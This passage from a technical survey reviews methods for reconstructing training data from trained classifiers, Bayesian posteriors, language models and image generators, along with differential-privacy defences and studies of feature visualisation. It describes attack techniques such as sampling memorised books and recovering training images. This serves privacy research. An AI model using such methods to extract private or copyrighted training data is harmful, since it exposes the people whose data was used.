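where ‖α‖₁ and ‖α̂‖₁ are the summed sizes of the true and the reconstructed coefficients. Since each of the n true coefficients is at least c, this is never less than dn⁴. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, dn⁴ is about 300 billion, a million times dn. The experiments succeed at far smaller widths, so the theorem establishes that recovery is possible without locating the threshold.

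The requirement falls if the data lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Only the part of the random matrix V inside this subspace affects the features, and that part is a random matrix with r columns. Tansley and colleagues can therefore replace d with r in the bound if the attacker knows the subspace.

If training also changes the first layer and uses no weight decay, the attacker can estimate the subspace from the change in that layer's weights. Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic examples with 60 values each, all from a 30-dimensional subspace. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the weights changed along them, showed that the change dropped sharply after the 30th direction. Searching only this subspace required a network about half as wide as the full search did.

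The method also helps when the training set is small, because n images never span more than n dimensions. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, it reduces the search from 307,200 unknown values to 10,000. But the attacker needs the starting weights, because without them the random part of the first layer hides the change made by training.

### Splitting and merging examples

*No Prior, No Leakage* is much less favourable to the attacker. It proves that the KKT loss can have infinitely many exact solutions if the attacker has no prior on the inputs.

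The proof relies on ReLU being piecewise linear. As long as an input changes without switching any unit on or off, its parameter gradient is Ax + c, where the matrix A and vector c are fixed. So if several examples have the same label and the same units on, their total contribution to the weights depends only on Σλᵢ and Σλᵢxᵢ.

Take the point (2, 0) with multiplier 3. An attacker could replace it with (2, 1), with multiplier 2, and (2, −2), with multiplier 1. The multipliers still add up to 3, and the weighted sum is still

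2 · (2, 1) + 1 · (2, −2) = (6, 0) = 3 · (2, 0).

If the same units stay on, the new points account for the weights exactly as well as the old one. Conversely, (2, 1) and (2, −2) can merge into their weighted average. In general, a point x with multiplier λ can split into x + αν, with multiplier βλ/(α + β), and x − βν, with multiplier αλ/(α + β), for any direction ν.

In most directions, the two halves of a split can't move far before some unit switches on or off. However, at an exact KKT point, every unit's first-layer weights are a linear combination of the training examples. Moving an input at right angles to all the training examples therefore changes no unit's value, so the two halves can move apart without limit in those directions. The 500 images in the CIFAR-10 experiment span at most 500 of the 3,072 input dimensions, which leaves at least 2,572 independent directions of this kind.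 The new points also lie exactly on the margin, so checking the network's output doesn't distinguish them from real training examples there.

These distant alternatives look like training images with a noise pattern added to one copy and subtracted from another. An attacker could exclude many of them by limiting pixel values. At an exact KKT point, restricting the search to the span of the first-layer weights would remove the off-data directions. Splits and merges within the data's subspace would still be possible. But two different photographs rarely activate exactly the same units in a wide network, so there should be few chances to merge them.

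The paper also covers networks that have only approximately converged. Let ε be the remaining mismatch between the weights and the weighted sum of parameter gradients. For directions at right angles to the data, the guaranteed length of a split is proportional to 1/ε, so it grows as the network approaches convergence. *No Prior, No Leakage* concludes that longer training makes recovery harder.

That conclusion comes from the theorems, and the paper has no experiment that varies the training time. The theorems describe which solutions exist but don't predict which one a search will find. In Oz and colleagues' experiments, recovery improved during training and then levelled off.

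Two experiments in the paper tested how much the attack depends on knowing the scale of the data. In one, a network learned to classify 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. The attack started its candidates on spheres of different radii. Every run ended with a KKT loss between 330 and 332, but the best reconstructions were further from the training points when the starting radius was wrong. The attacker therefore couldn't have used the final loss to recognise a good reconstruction. But a loss of 330 is far from zero, so these runs hadn't reached the exact alternative solutions that the theorems describe.

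The other experiment adjusted the first-layer biases of a CIFAR-10 network from Haim and colleagues, so that the network behaved as if all its training images had been shifted by a constant. The attack had no penalty for pixels outside the normal range. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they showed nothing useful. Many reconstructions resembled averages of several images.

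The paper suggests shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but acknowledges that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. The range of pixel values in ordinary photographs is public knowledge, so the result may matter more for data whose scale an outsider can't guess.

*Data Reconstruction* uses splitting to help the attacker. When the search stalls, the method replaces a candidate with several slightly different copies whose multipliers add up to the original multiplier. The copies can then move apart in directions that reduce the loss. This improved several existing attacks.

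### Why the theorems disagree

The theorems make different assumptions about the network and the attacker:

| Source | Network | Loss | Attacker's knowledge besides the final weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iurada and colleagues | Random first layer, trained output layer | Squared | Starting weights, input length, n, span of the training features | Every candidate is close to a training example if p is well above dn |
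| Tansley and colleagues | Random first layer, trained output layer | Squared | Starting weights, input length, n | Approximate recovery of every example in a very wide network |
| *Data Reconstruction* | One hidden layer, activation a power of 3 or more | Logistic | Input length | Unique margin examples in a very wide network |
| *No Prior, No Leakage* | One hidden layer, ReLU | Logistic or exponential | None | Infinitely many solutions |

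Fixing the length of the inputs rules out simple splits and merges. The point (2, 0) has length 2, while (2, 1) and (2, −2) have lengths of about 2.2 and 2.8. In general, a weighted average of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so a point and the two points it splits into can't all have the same length. But in three or more dimensions, two examples with equal multipliers can still rotate together around the line from the origin through their midpoint, which preserves their lengths and their sum. The same units must again stay on.

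The starting weights matter because some of their randomness can remain in the first layer after training. In a random features model, the first layer has random weights in every direction, so moving an input off the data subspace changes its features. At an exact KKT point this randomness is gone, and such a move changes nothing in the network. The leftover randomness that adds noise to gradient ascent can therefore make training examples easier to identify, if the attacker knows the starting weights and can account for that randomness.

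The loss affects how many training examples can be recovered. With the logistic loss, even a unique solution would include only those on the margin.

Knowing n rules out solutions made only by splitting points, since each split adds a point. A solution that combines a split with a merge is still possible because the number of points stays the same.

Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack falls between these cases. Their network had about 2.7 times as many weights as dn, its first layer started with very little randomness, and the search used the correct range of pixel values. The attack recovered a minority of the images, which is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from any of them.

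### Recovering sums from a Bayesian posterior

Even if the weights don't determine the individual training examples, they may determine some statistics of those examples. Wynne (2025) works out which ones in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*. A Bayesian model has a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data, instead of a single set of trained weights. Developers sometimes publish samples from the posterior.

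Wynne's attack searches for substitute examples z₁ to z_M, with coefficients c₁ to c_M, that would lead to the same posterior. It compares how the logarithm of each posterior density changes with the parameters θ. The difference between the two derivatives is

Σₙ ∇_θ log l(θ, xₙ) − Σₘ cₘ ∇_θ log l(θ, zₘ),

where l(θ, x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to example x. The attack minimises the average squared length of this difference over the posterior. The attacker doesn't know the first sum, but integration by parts removes the need for it, and the published samples are enough.

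Two datasets with equal sums for every θ have the same posterior, so the attack can recover only what these sums determine. Suppose the model estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The derivative for one example is x − θ, and the sum over N examples is Σxₙ − Nθ. The posterior therefore reveals only the number of examples and their total, so the attack cannot distinguish {1, 2, 6} from {3, 3, 3}.

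Wynne tested the attack on a published regression model that predicts 434 children's test scores from their mothers' IQ scores. From 1,000 posterior samples, it recovered the number of children and the mean and variance of both sets of scores. It couldn't recover the scores of any particular family, because many datasets share these statistics. But group statistics can be sensitive if the developer meant to keep them private.

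The same analysis applies to an ordinary network if a single set of trained weights replaces the posterior. The recoverable statistics are then sums of parameter gradients. In a ReLU network, for examples that share a label and activate the same units, these sums reduce to Σλᵢ and Σλᵢxᵢ, the two quantities that splitting preserves. A wider network has more units that can switch on or off, so it generally distinguishes more inputs and gives more sums. This fits the finding that wider networks are easier to attack.

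### When only one example is unknown

Anyone who knows a sum and all but one of its terms can work out the missing term. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies a similar problem, in which an attacker has the trained weights, the training algorithm and every training example except one.

The attack is exact for logistic regression. At the minimum of the loss, all the examples' derivatives sum to zero. Each example contributes sᵢxᵢ to the derivative for the weights and sᵢ to the derivative for the intercept, where sᵢ is the predicted probability minus the correct label. Suppose the known examples contribute totals of (−0.6, −0.2) and −0.2. The missing example must then contribute (0.6, 0.2) and 0.2, so it is (0.6, 0.2)/0.2 = (3, 1).

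This takes only d + 1 parameters, however large the training set. It is consistent with the dn threshold because the attacker's knowledge reduces the number of unknown input values from dn to d.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train a second network to carry out the attack. The attacker trains many imitation models, each on the known data plus a different extra example. The second network learns to turn a model's weights into an image of its extra example, and the attacker then applies it to the real model. The attack recovered recognisable images from a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 55,000 weights, about the number of pixel values in 18 CIFAR-10 images. It worked considerably better when the attacker knew the starting weights, but didn't require the order of the training batches.

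Few real attackers know this much, but Balle and colleagues chose this attacker because a defence that works against it also works against any attacker who knows less.

### Differential privacy

Such a defence has to limit what the weights reveal about any one example. Differential privacy does this by making training random. Let A be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be any two training sets that differ in one example. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if

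Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible trained models. Here ε measures the loss of privacy, and a smaller value gives more protection. A common method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. It satisfies a slightly weaker version of the definition, which allows a small probability of failure.

The definition limits reconstruction. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of producing a good enough reconstruction from a model trained without the target example. Replacing some other example with the target multiplies the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most e^ε, so the chance of success is at most e^ε · κ.

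If the target consists of 3,072 random bits and the attacker must guess them all, κ is 2⁻³⁰⁷². With ε = 5, the chance of success is at most 148 times that, which is still negligible. The bound becomes useless only when ε reaches about 2,130. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, an ε that grows more slowly than d is enough to prevent reconstruction.

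Preventing membership inference requires a much smaller ε. If the attacker only has to decide which of two equally likely examples was in the training set, guessing succeeds half the time. At ε = 5, the definition allows a success rate of up to 99.3%. Consistent with this, Balle and colleagues found that DP-SGD stopped their best reconstruction attacks at values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference. They report that protecting against reconstruction reduced accuracy only slightly.

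This guarantee depends on the baseline κ but, unlike a secret shift of the data, not on the attacker failing to guess something about the training procedure. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a study of differential privacy against practical attackers, notes that a limit on the success rate may mean little without κ, because the rate depends heavily on the data and on what counts as a good reconstruction.

Photographs are much easier to guess than random bits. If an attacker has narrowed the target down to 1,000 equally likely photographs, κ is 0.1%. At ε = 5 the chance of success could be as high as 15%, and at ε = 7 the bound gives no protection.

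## Recovering training data from language models and image generators

Language models and image generators are built to produce new data, so they learn p(x), the probability of the data themselves, which classifiers do not. If such a model has memorised a training example, it assigns that example an unusually high probability, and an attacker can recover it by sampling from the model. This avoids searching over pixels or solving equations involving the weights, the methods used to attack small classifiers.

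A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability that it continues a prompt p with the tokens y₁ to y_ℓ is the product

q(y|p) = q(y₁|p) · q(y₂|p, y₁) · … · q(y_ℓ|p, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1}).

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it produces a particular 50-token passage in 61% of attempts. At 0.9 per token the figure is 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is about one attempt in 10¹⁵.

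### Counting copied text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues drew 200,000 samples from GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, and inspected those to which it assigned the highest probability. They found the full text of a software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site. The guidelines appeared in several hundred samples. All the memorised text they found this way had probably occurred many times in the training data. High probability alone was an unreliable sign of memorisation, because the model also assigned it to repetitive strings that it had not memorised.

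Later work used a stricter criterion. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues generated a billion tokens per model and counted runs of 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes another common test, which supplies the first 50 tokens of a known training passage and checks whether the model produces the next 50. This test shows what someone who already has part of the text can confirm, which may differ from what an outsider could discover.

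A model can also produce the right words because they are predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 correctly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, based on the later passages, was 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single false match was text the model had seen in training.

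Cooper and colleagues also developed a test that uses the probability of a passage instead of a yes-or-no match. For a passage s and N control passages that the model can't have memorised, they compute

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls at least as probable as s) / (N + 1).

A small value means that hardly any unseen passage is as probable as s. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the test detected memorisation in 2.64% of the 50-token passages and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, after subtracting the false-positive rate. Short passages produce more exact matches, but each match is weaker evidence of memorisation.

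Cooper and colleagues tested how much of several whole books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They compared each book in its training data with a later book by the same author, from which they removed quotations of older texts. To count as memorised, a 50-token passage had to be more probable than any remaining passage of that length in the later book. This threshold ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Because a passage's probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, even 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average (geometric mean) of about 38% per token. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of a fourth book.

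Much of this text is out of reach of sampling. A passage with probability p appears at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability of p = 10⁻²¹ of generating a passage in one attempt, an attacker needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. With 100,000 attempts per passage, each starting from the true preceding text, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. A model can therefore memorise far more of a book than anyone could extract by sampling.

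Commercial systems try to block such copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered between 4% and 96% of one novel nearly verbatim from four systems available in 2025. They recovered 10% or less in most of their experiments with other books.

### Copies from image generators

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues published the best-known early study of recovering training images from diffusion models in 2023, as recounted in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026). Carlini's team generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of Stable Diffusion's 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. Independent samples would normally differ, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged pictures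 with the training data. A strict pixel-distance criterion confirmed 94 copies, and manual inspection raised the total to 109. They also generated about a million images from 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and found copies of 1,280 training images.

The choice of baseline matters for images too. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, examined 61 images that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4. They measured similarity with SSCD, a network designed to detect copied pictures. They first tested whether the pictures generated from a caption were more similar to that caption's training image than to random images. This test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images, because any picture that fits a caption will somewhat resemble the image it describes.

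A fairer test compares each image's similarity score with the scores of control images, each scored with its own caption. With 300 controls and an expected false-positive share of at most 5%, this test confirmed 36 of the 61 images. The score was the median over all the pictures generated from a caption, so the test missed images that the model copies only occasionally. Using the highest similarity instead confirmed about 46. Only 39 of 1,826 generated pictures were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced five images. Most of the others that resembled a memorised image shared its layout. This evidence comes from one list of images and three closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't show how much current generators copy.

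Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorised images from the same model without captions or training data. They repeatedly added noise to a picture and let the model remove it. The picture often became a scene that then persisted for thousands of rounds, and reverse image searches found near-duplicates of many such scenes online.

Some newer image generators work more like language models, turning an image into tokens and predicting them in sequence. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, tested three of these, all trained on ImageNet. For each model, they chose the 5,000 training photographs whose tokens the model predicted best, then gave it the first few tokens of each photograph and had it generate the rest. They counted a completion as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.75. They found 698 copies from VAR-d30,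 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H.

The method produced no copies of photographs outside the training set, so the supplied tokens alone don't explain the matches. But Kowalczuk and colleagues started with the training photographs, while Carlini and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion only captions. The much smaller number of attempts per copy therefore doesn't by itself show that these models leak more than diffusion models.

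### Duplication, size and prompts

If an image appears 100 times in the training data, its loss counts 100 times in the total, so fitting it exactly reduces the total loss more than if it appeared once. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this effect to strengthen memorisation for its tests, by repeating chosen images more often during fine-tuning. Duplication also weakens the protection that differential privacy gives single examples, because removing one copy leaves the others.

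Parts of an image can also be duplicated. Two of the scenes Sharma and Martiniani recovered were furnished rooms that online shops use as templates, pasting a different artwork onto the wall for each product. The model reliably regenerated the room, but details such as the artwork kept changing.

The size of the training set matters for a similar reason. For a diffusion model, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a denoiser that always leads back to one of the training images. A network can come close to this if it has few images to fit. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images:

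| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The network has 3.9 million weights, about as many as there are pixel values in 1,270 of these images. Copying therefore faded at roughly the training-set size given by the dn threshold for classifiers. This may be a coincidence, and the longer run shows that the number of weights isn't the only factor.

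Larger models generally memorise more. Nasr and colleagues extracted more text from the larger models within each family. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports less verbatim memorisation in a 1-billion-weight Llama model than in a 3-billion-weight one trained under the same conditions. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted no images from the smaller versions of their three generators.

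A longer prompt should help because it leaves fewer possible continuations. Suppose a four-word phrase occurs in 1,000 documents and continues differently in each. Even a model that has memorised all of them should give each continuation a probability of only about 0.1%. If a 50-token prompt occurs in just one document, the same model can give its continuation a probability close to 1. The prompt's content also matters. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that many of the photographs they extracted had unusual backgrounds. They suggest that a model given part of such a background is led to the one photograph that contained it. A specific caption may work in the same way. Sharma and Martiniani cite earlier findings that copying is common in models that take captions and much rarer in models that don't.

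### Selecting text that matches a change in the weights

Sampling uses only a model's outputs. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights to approximate the fine-tuning data. Developers often publish a language model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ_f, but not the data they used. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually to account for the difference between θ₀ and θ_f, as the attacks on image classifiers adjust pixels. Morris and colleagues therefore select existing texts from a large public corpus.

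A training step on a text moves the weights in some direction. The method selects a set of texts whose combined movement points from θ₀ towards θ_f. Choosing the texts that individually match best works badly because those texts tend to be alike. Suppose the weights moved in the direction (1, 1), and three texts would move them by (1, 0.6), (1, 0.5) and (0.3, 1). The first two are the best individual matches, but their sum, (2, 1.1), is further from the direction (1, 1) than the sum of the first and third, (1.3, 1.6). The method therefore adds texts one at a time, taking account of those already chosen. To save computation, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses them.

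For classification, the fine-tuned model first labels all the candidate texts. Morris and colleagues selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new GPT-2 model on them, and tested it on the original task:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
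| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

In a test without class labels on Llama-3.2-3B, the selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the original data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

The selected texts were useful substitutes for the originals but hardly more similar to them than random texts were. In the Llama test, vocabulary overlap was 85.0% for the selected texts and 85.1% for random ones, and a distance based on sentence meaning was 1.329 and 1.331 respectively. For news topics, the distance fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.07. When Morris and colleagues checked the measure by replacing selected texts with real training examples, the distance fell to 0.685.

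Two sets of texts can move the weights in nearly the same direction without sharing a sentence, so a good match doesn't identify the originals. The method also can only return texts that are in the corpus. Some of the accuracy comes from the labels rather than the choice of texts. Random passages labelled by the fine-tuned model gave 65.6% accuracy on a task where guessing would give about 25%.

Morris and colleagues also mixed the real fine-tuning data into the corpus, and the results improved as the share of real data grew. They suggest that an attacker might be able to locate leaked data this way. But a random selection would also improve with a larger share of real data, so this is weak evidence that the method can pick out the real examples.

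### Activation maximisation for text

The same obstacle affects attempts to find text that strongly activates a chosen unit, because tokens cannot be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. One solution is to search over the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then round each list to the nearest real token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that the rounding can destroy the activation. Another method, which uses weighted mixtures of tokens, failed on the language model BERT but had moderate success on smaller models.

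Thompson and colleagues swap whole tokens instead. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would raise the activation. The search tests some of the promising swaps on the model and keeps the best. Without further constraints, they explain, the result is gibberish, because fluent text is a small part of all possible token sequences and nothing draws the search towards it. They therefore add a fluency penalty and maximise

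f(t) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log q(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ),

where f(t) is the activation for a text t of n tokens, q is a language model's probability for the next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the log-probability of the text. It plays the role of log p(x), the term that a classifier can't supply and that image priors only approximate.

One experiment on Pythia-12B searched for 12-token prompts that make "dog" the most likely next token without using the word itself. A fairly fluent result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", had a perplexity of 91, compared with about 40 for ordinary 12-token extracts from a large text collection. With this prompt, the logit for "dog" was 0.97 above that of the next most likely token. The highest-scoring prompt, which began "canine reading Bh triv", increased that lead to 4.62 but had a perplexity of 18,840.

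The search also found inputs that a dataset would rarely contain. One unit responded strongly to "for example" and "i.e.", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and even more strongly to some combinations of these phrases. But the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting texts, so a single run can miss what a unit responds to.

As with the noise in images, text can score highly without being natural. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) also shows this, by optimising prompts to reproduce a model's behaviour on an ordinary prompt. The optimised prompts are often unintelligible. A fluency penalty made them more readable but a worse match for the original.

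Newer results suggest that the resemblance is limited. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested token swapping on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. Three people rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature detects. Without a fluency penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.645). Adding the penalty barely changed the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. For images, by contrast, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

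Much of the gibberish in these experiments therefore seems to come from searches that got stuck. Swapping a token is a large change, so the gradient predicts its effect poorly. Useful swaps were spread almost evenly across the candidates that the gradient ranked highly, although the top ranks contained more of the largest improvements. ADAPT uses the model's own predictions to build its starting texts and to choose some later swaps. It reached higher activations than plain token swapping for 70.4% of 486 features, and its prompts were clearer. A prior can thus help the search even if penalising unlikely text does not.

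One of the raters was also an author of the study. The features may explain part of the contrast with images, since sparse autoencoders are designed to give each feature a single meaning. Text also leaves less room for hidden patterns. An image can combine thousands of changes that are each too faint to see, while a ten-token prompt has only ten tokens to change, each a visible word or fragment.

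## Whether feature visualisations explain what a network does

Activation maximisation produces recognisable pictures under the right constraints, but these can still mislead people about what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* uses three GoogLeNet units to illustrate its claim that optimised images separate the causes of a unit's activation from mere correlates. The photographs that most activate these units suggest baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the optimised images suggest stripes, snouts and a fluffy texture.

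If this is right, the optimised images should help people predict what a unit will do. Someone who has seen the stripes in the optimised image should expect a striped shirt to activate the "baseball" unit. They should also expect covering the stitching on a ball to lower the activation more than covering the plain leather. Their predictions should be better than those of someone who has seen only photographs, which don't show whether the unit responds to the ball or its stripes.

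### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the activations of GoogLeNet channels. Each participant saw two new photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. As a guide, they saw reference images for the same channel, which were either synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

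| Reference images shown | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Participants without reference images scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the synthetic images did help, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

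One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but the task has another limitation as a test of the original claim. If a unit detects stripes and most of its top photographs show baseballs, a participant who wrongly believes it detects baseballs will still usually choose correctly. The experiment shows that photographs are a better guide to which other photographs activate a unit, but not which kind of image better identifies what causes the activation.

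### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested causal understanding more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

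The main analysis covered 50 online participants in each of five groups. One group saw nine synthetic images for the channel, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area, and the fifth saw no reference images.

Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time. The other four groups were right 66% to 68% of the time, with no significant differences between them. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so lack of effort or experience doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the channel, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, reached 63%.

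This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do. But a square that covers a baseball hides both the ball and its stitching, so someone who thinks the unit detects balls and someone who thinks it detects stripes would give the same answer. Erasing only the stitching would distinguish the two explanations. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

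Both studies tested one visualisation method on one network. Fel and colleagues later found that MACO images helped people with a similar task, but they compared these images with an older kind of synthetic image and with no images, not with photographs.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge pictures made with their method, VITAL. Participants rated how well each picture fitted a class name, rated how closely pictures for internal units resembled photographs that activate those units, and described some pictures in their own words. VITAL did better than the older methods on all three tasks. These tasks measure whether people can recognise what a picture shows, and give little evidence about whether they can predict the network's behaviour. The resemblance task also favours VITAL, because the method optimises its pictures to share activation statistics with photographs that activate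 the unit.

### Whether synthetic images follow the same path through the network

A synthetic image and a photograph can both give a high score for "cat" while producing very different activations in the network's intermediate layers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They then examine whether visualisations can also mislead in a network that nobody has manipulated.

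They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen GoogLeNet classes and recorded the activations in every layer. In each layer, they measured how similarly two images rank the units, using Spearman's correlation. They then rescaled the result:

normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff),

where s_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, s_same compares photographs within a class, and s_diff compares photographs from different classes. Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.21 between a cat visualisation and a photograph of a cat. The normalised similarity is then 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.

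The normalised similarity was close to zero for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of unrelated things were. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

To test whether any unfamiliar image would give this result, they repeated the comparisons among photographs using two other datasets, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Through most of the network, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class were still more similar to each other than a visualisation was to ImageNet photographs of its class. So either unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, or the visualisations are much more unusual than these photographs.

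However, the measure covers every unit in a layer, including those that have no effect on the class score. Two photographs of aeroplanes may be similar partly because both contain sky. A visualisation that shows only wings would lack that similarity even if it activated exactly the units that the network uses to recognise aeroplanes. The result is strong evidence that the images differ inside the network, but weaker evidence that their class scores have different causes. Comparing only the units that affect the class score would be a better test.

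*Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers a partial remedy. Its search starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where f is the activation to increase, τ is a random crop with added noise, h gives the activations in a chosen layer, and λ controls how closely the image must match the photograph inside the network. If λ is too small, new features appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes. At intermediate values, the altered images followed paths similar to those of photographs of the class. On average, they were even closer to the photographs than the photographs were to each other.

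Some of this similarity is built in, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps the activations close to the photograph's. The pictures can also mislead. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and increased the score for "school bus", bus-like features appeared, although the iguana had strongly lowered that score. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides changes in areas that contributed little to the original score.

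Geirhos and colleagues warn that a visualisation can pass their test and still be wrong. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the visualisation of a unit that detects only grass might show a realistic cow on grass. The network would process this picture along the same path as a natural image, so it would pass, but it wouldn't reveal that the cow is irrelevant. Photographs pass the test automatically but have the same problem, which optimised images were supposed to solve. Pictures that take detail from a generator can have it too.

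### What the highest activation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a visualisation. They assume that the visualisation gives an observer the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and the values of those activations, f_min and f_max. The observer uses these to predict the activation for every other input.

If the observer always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, the error is never more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. By the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because for any unit and any method, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the error is at least half the range on some input.

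Two units with a single input between 0 and 1 show why:

A(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and B(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

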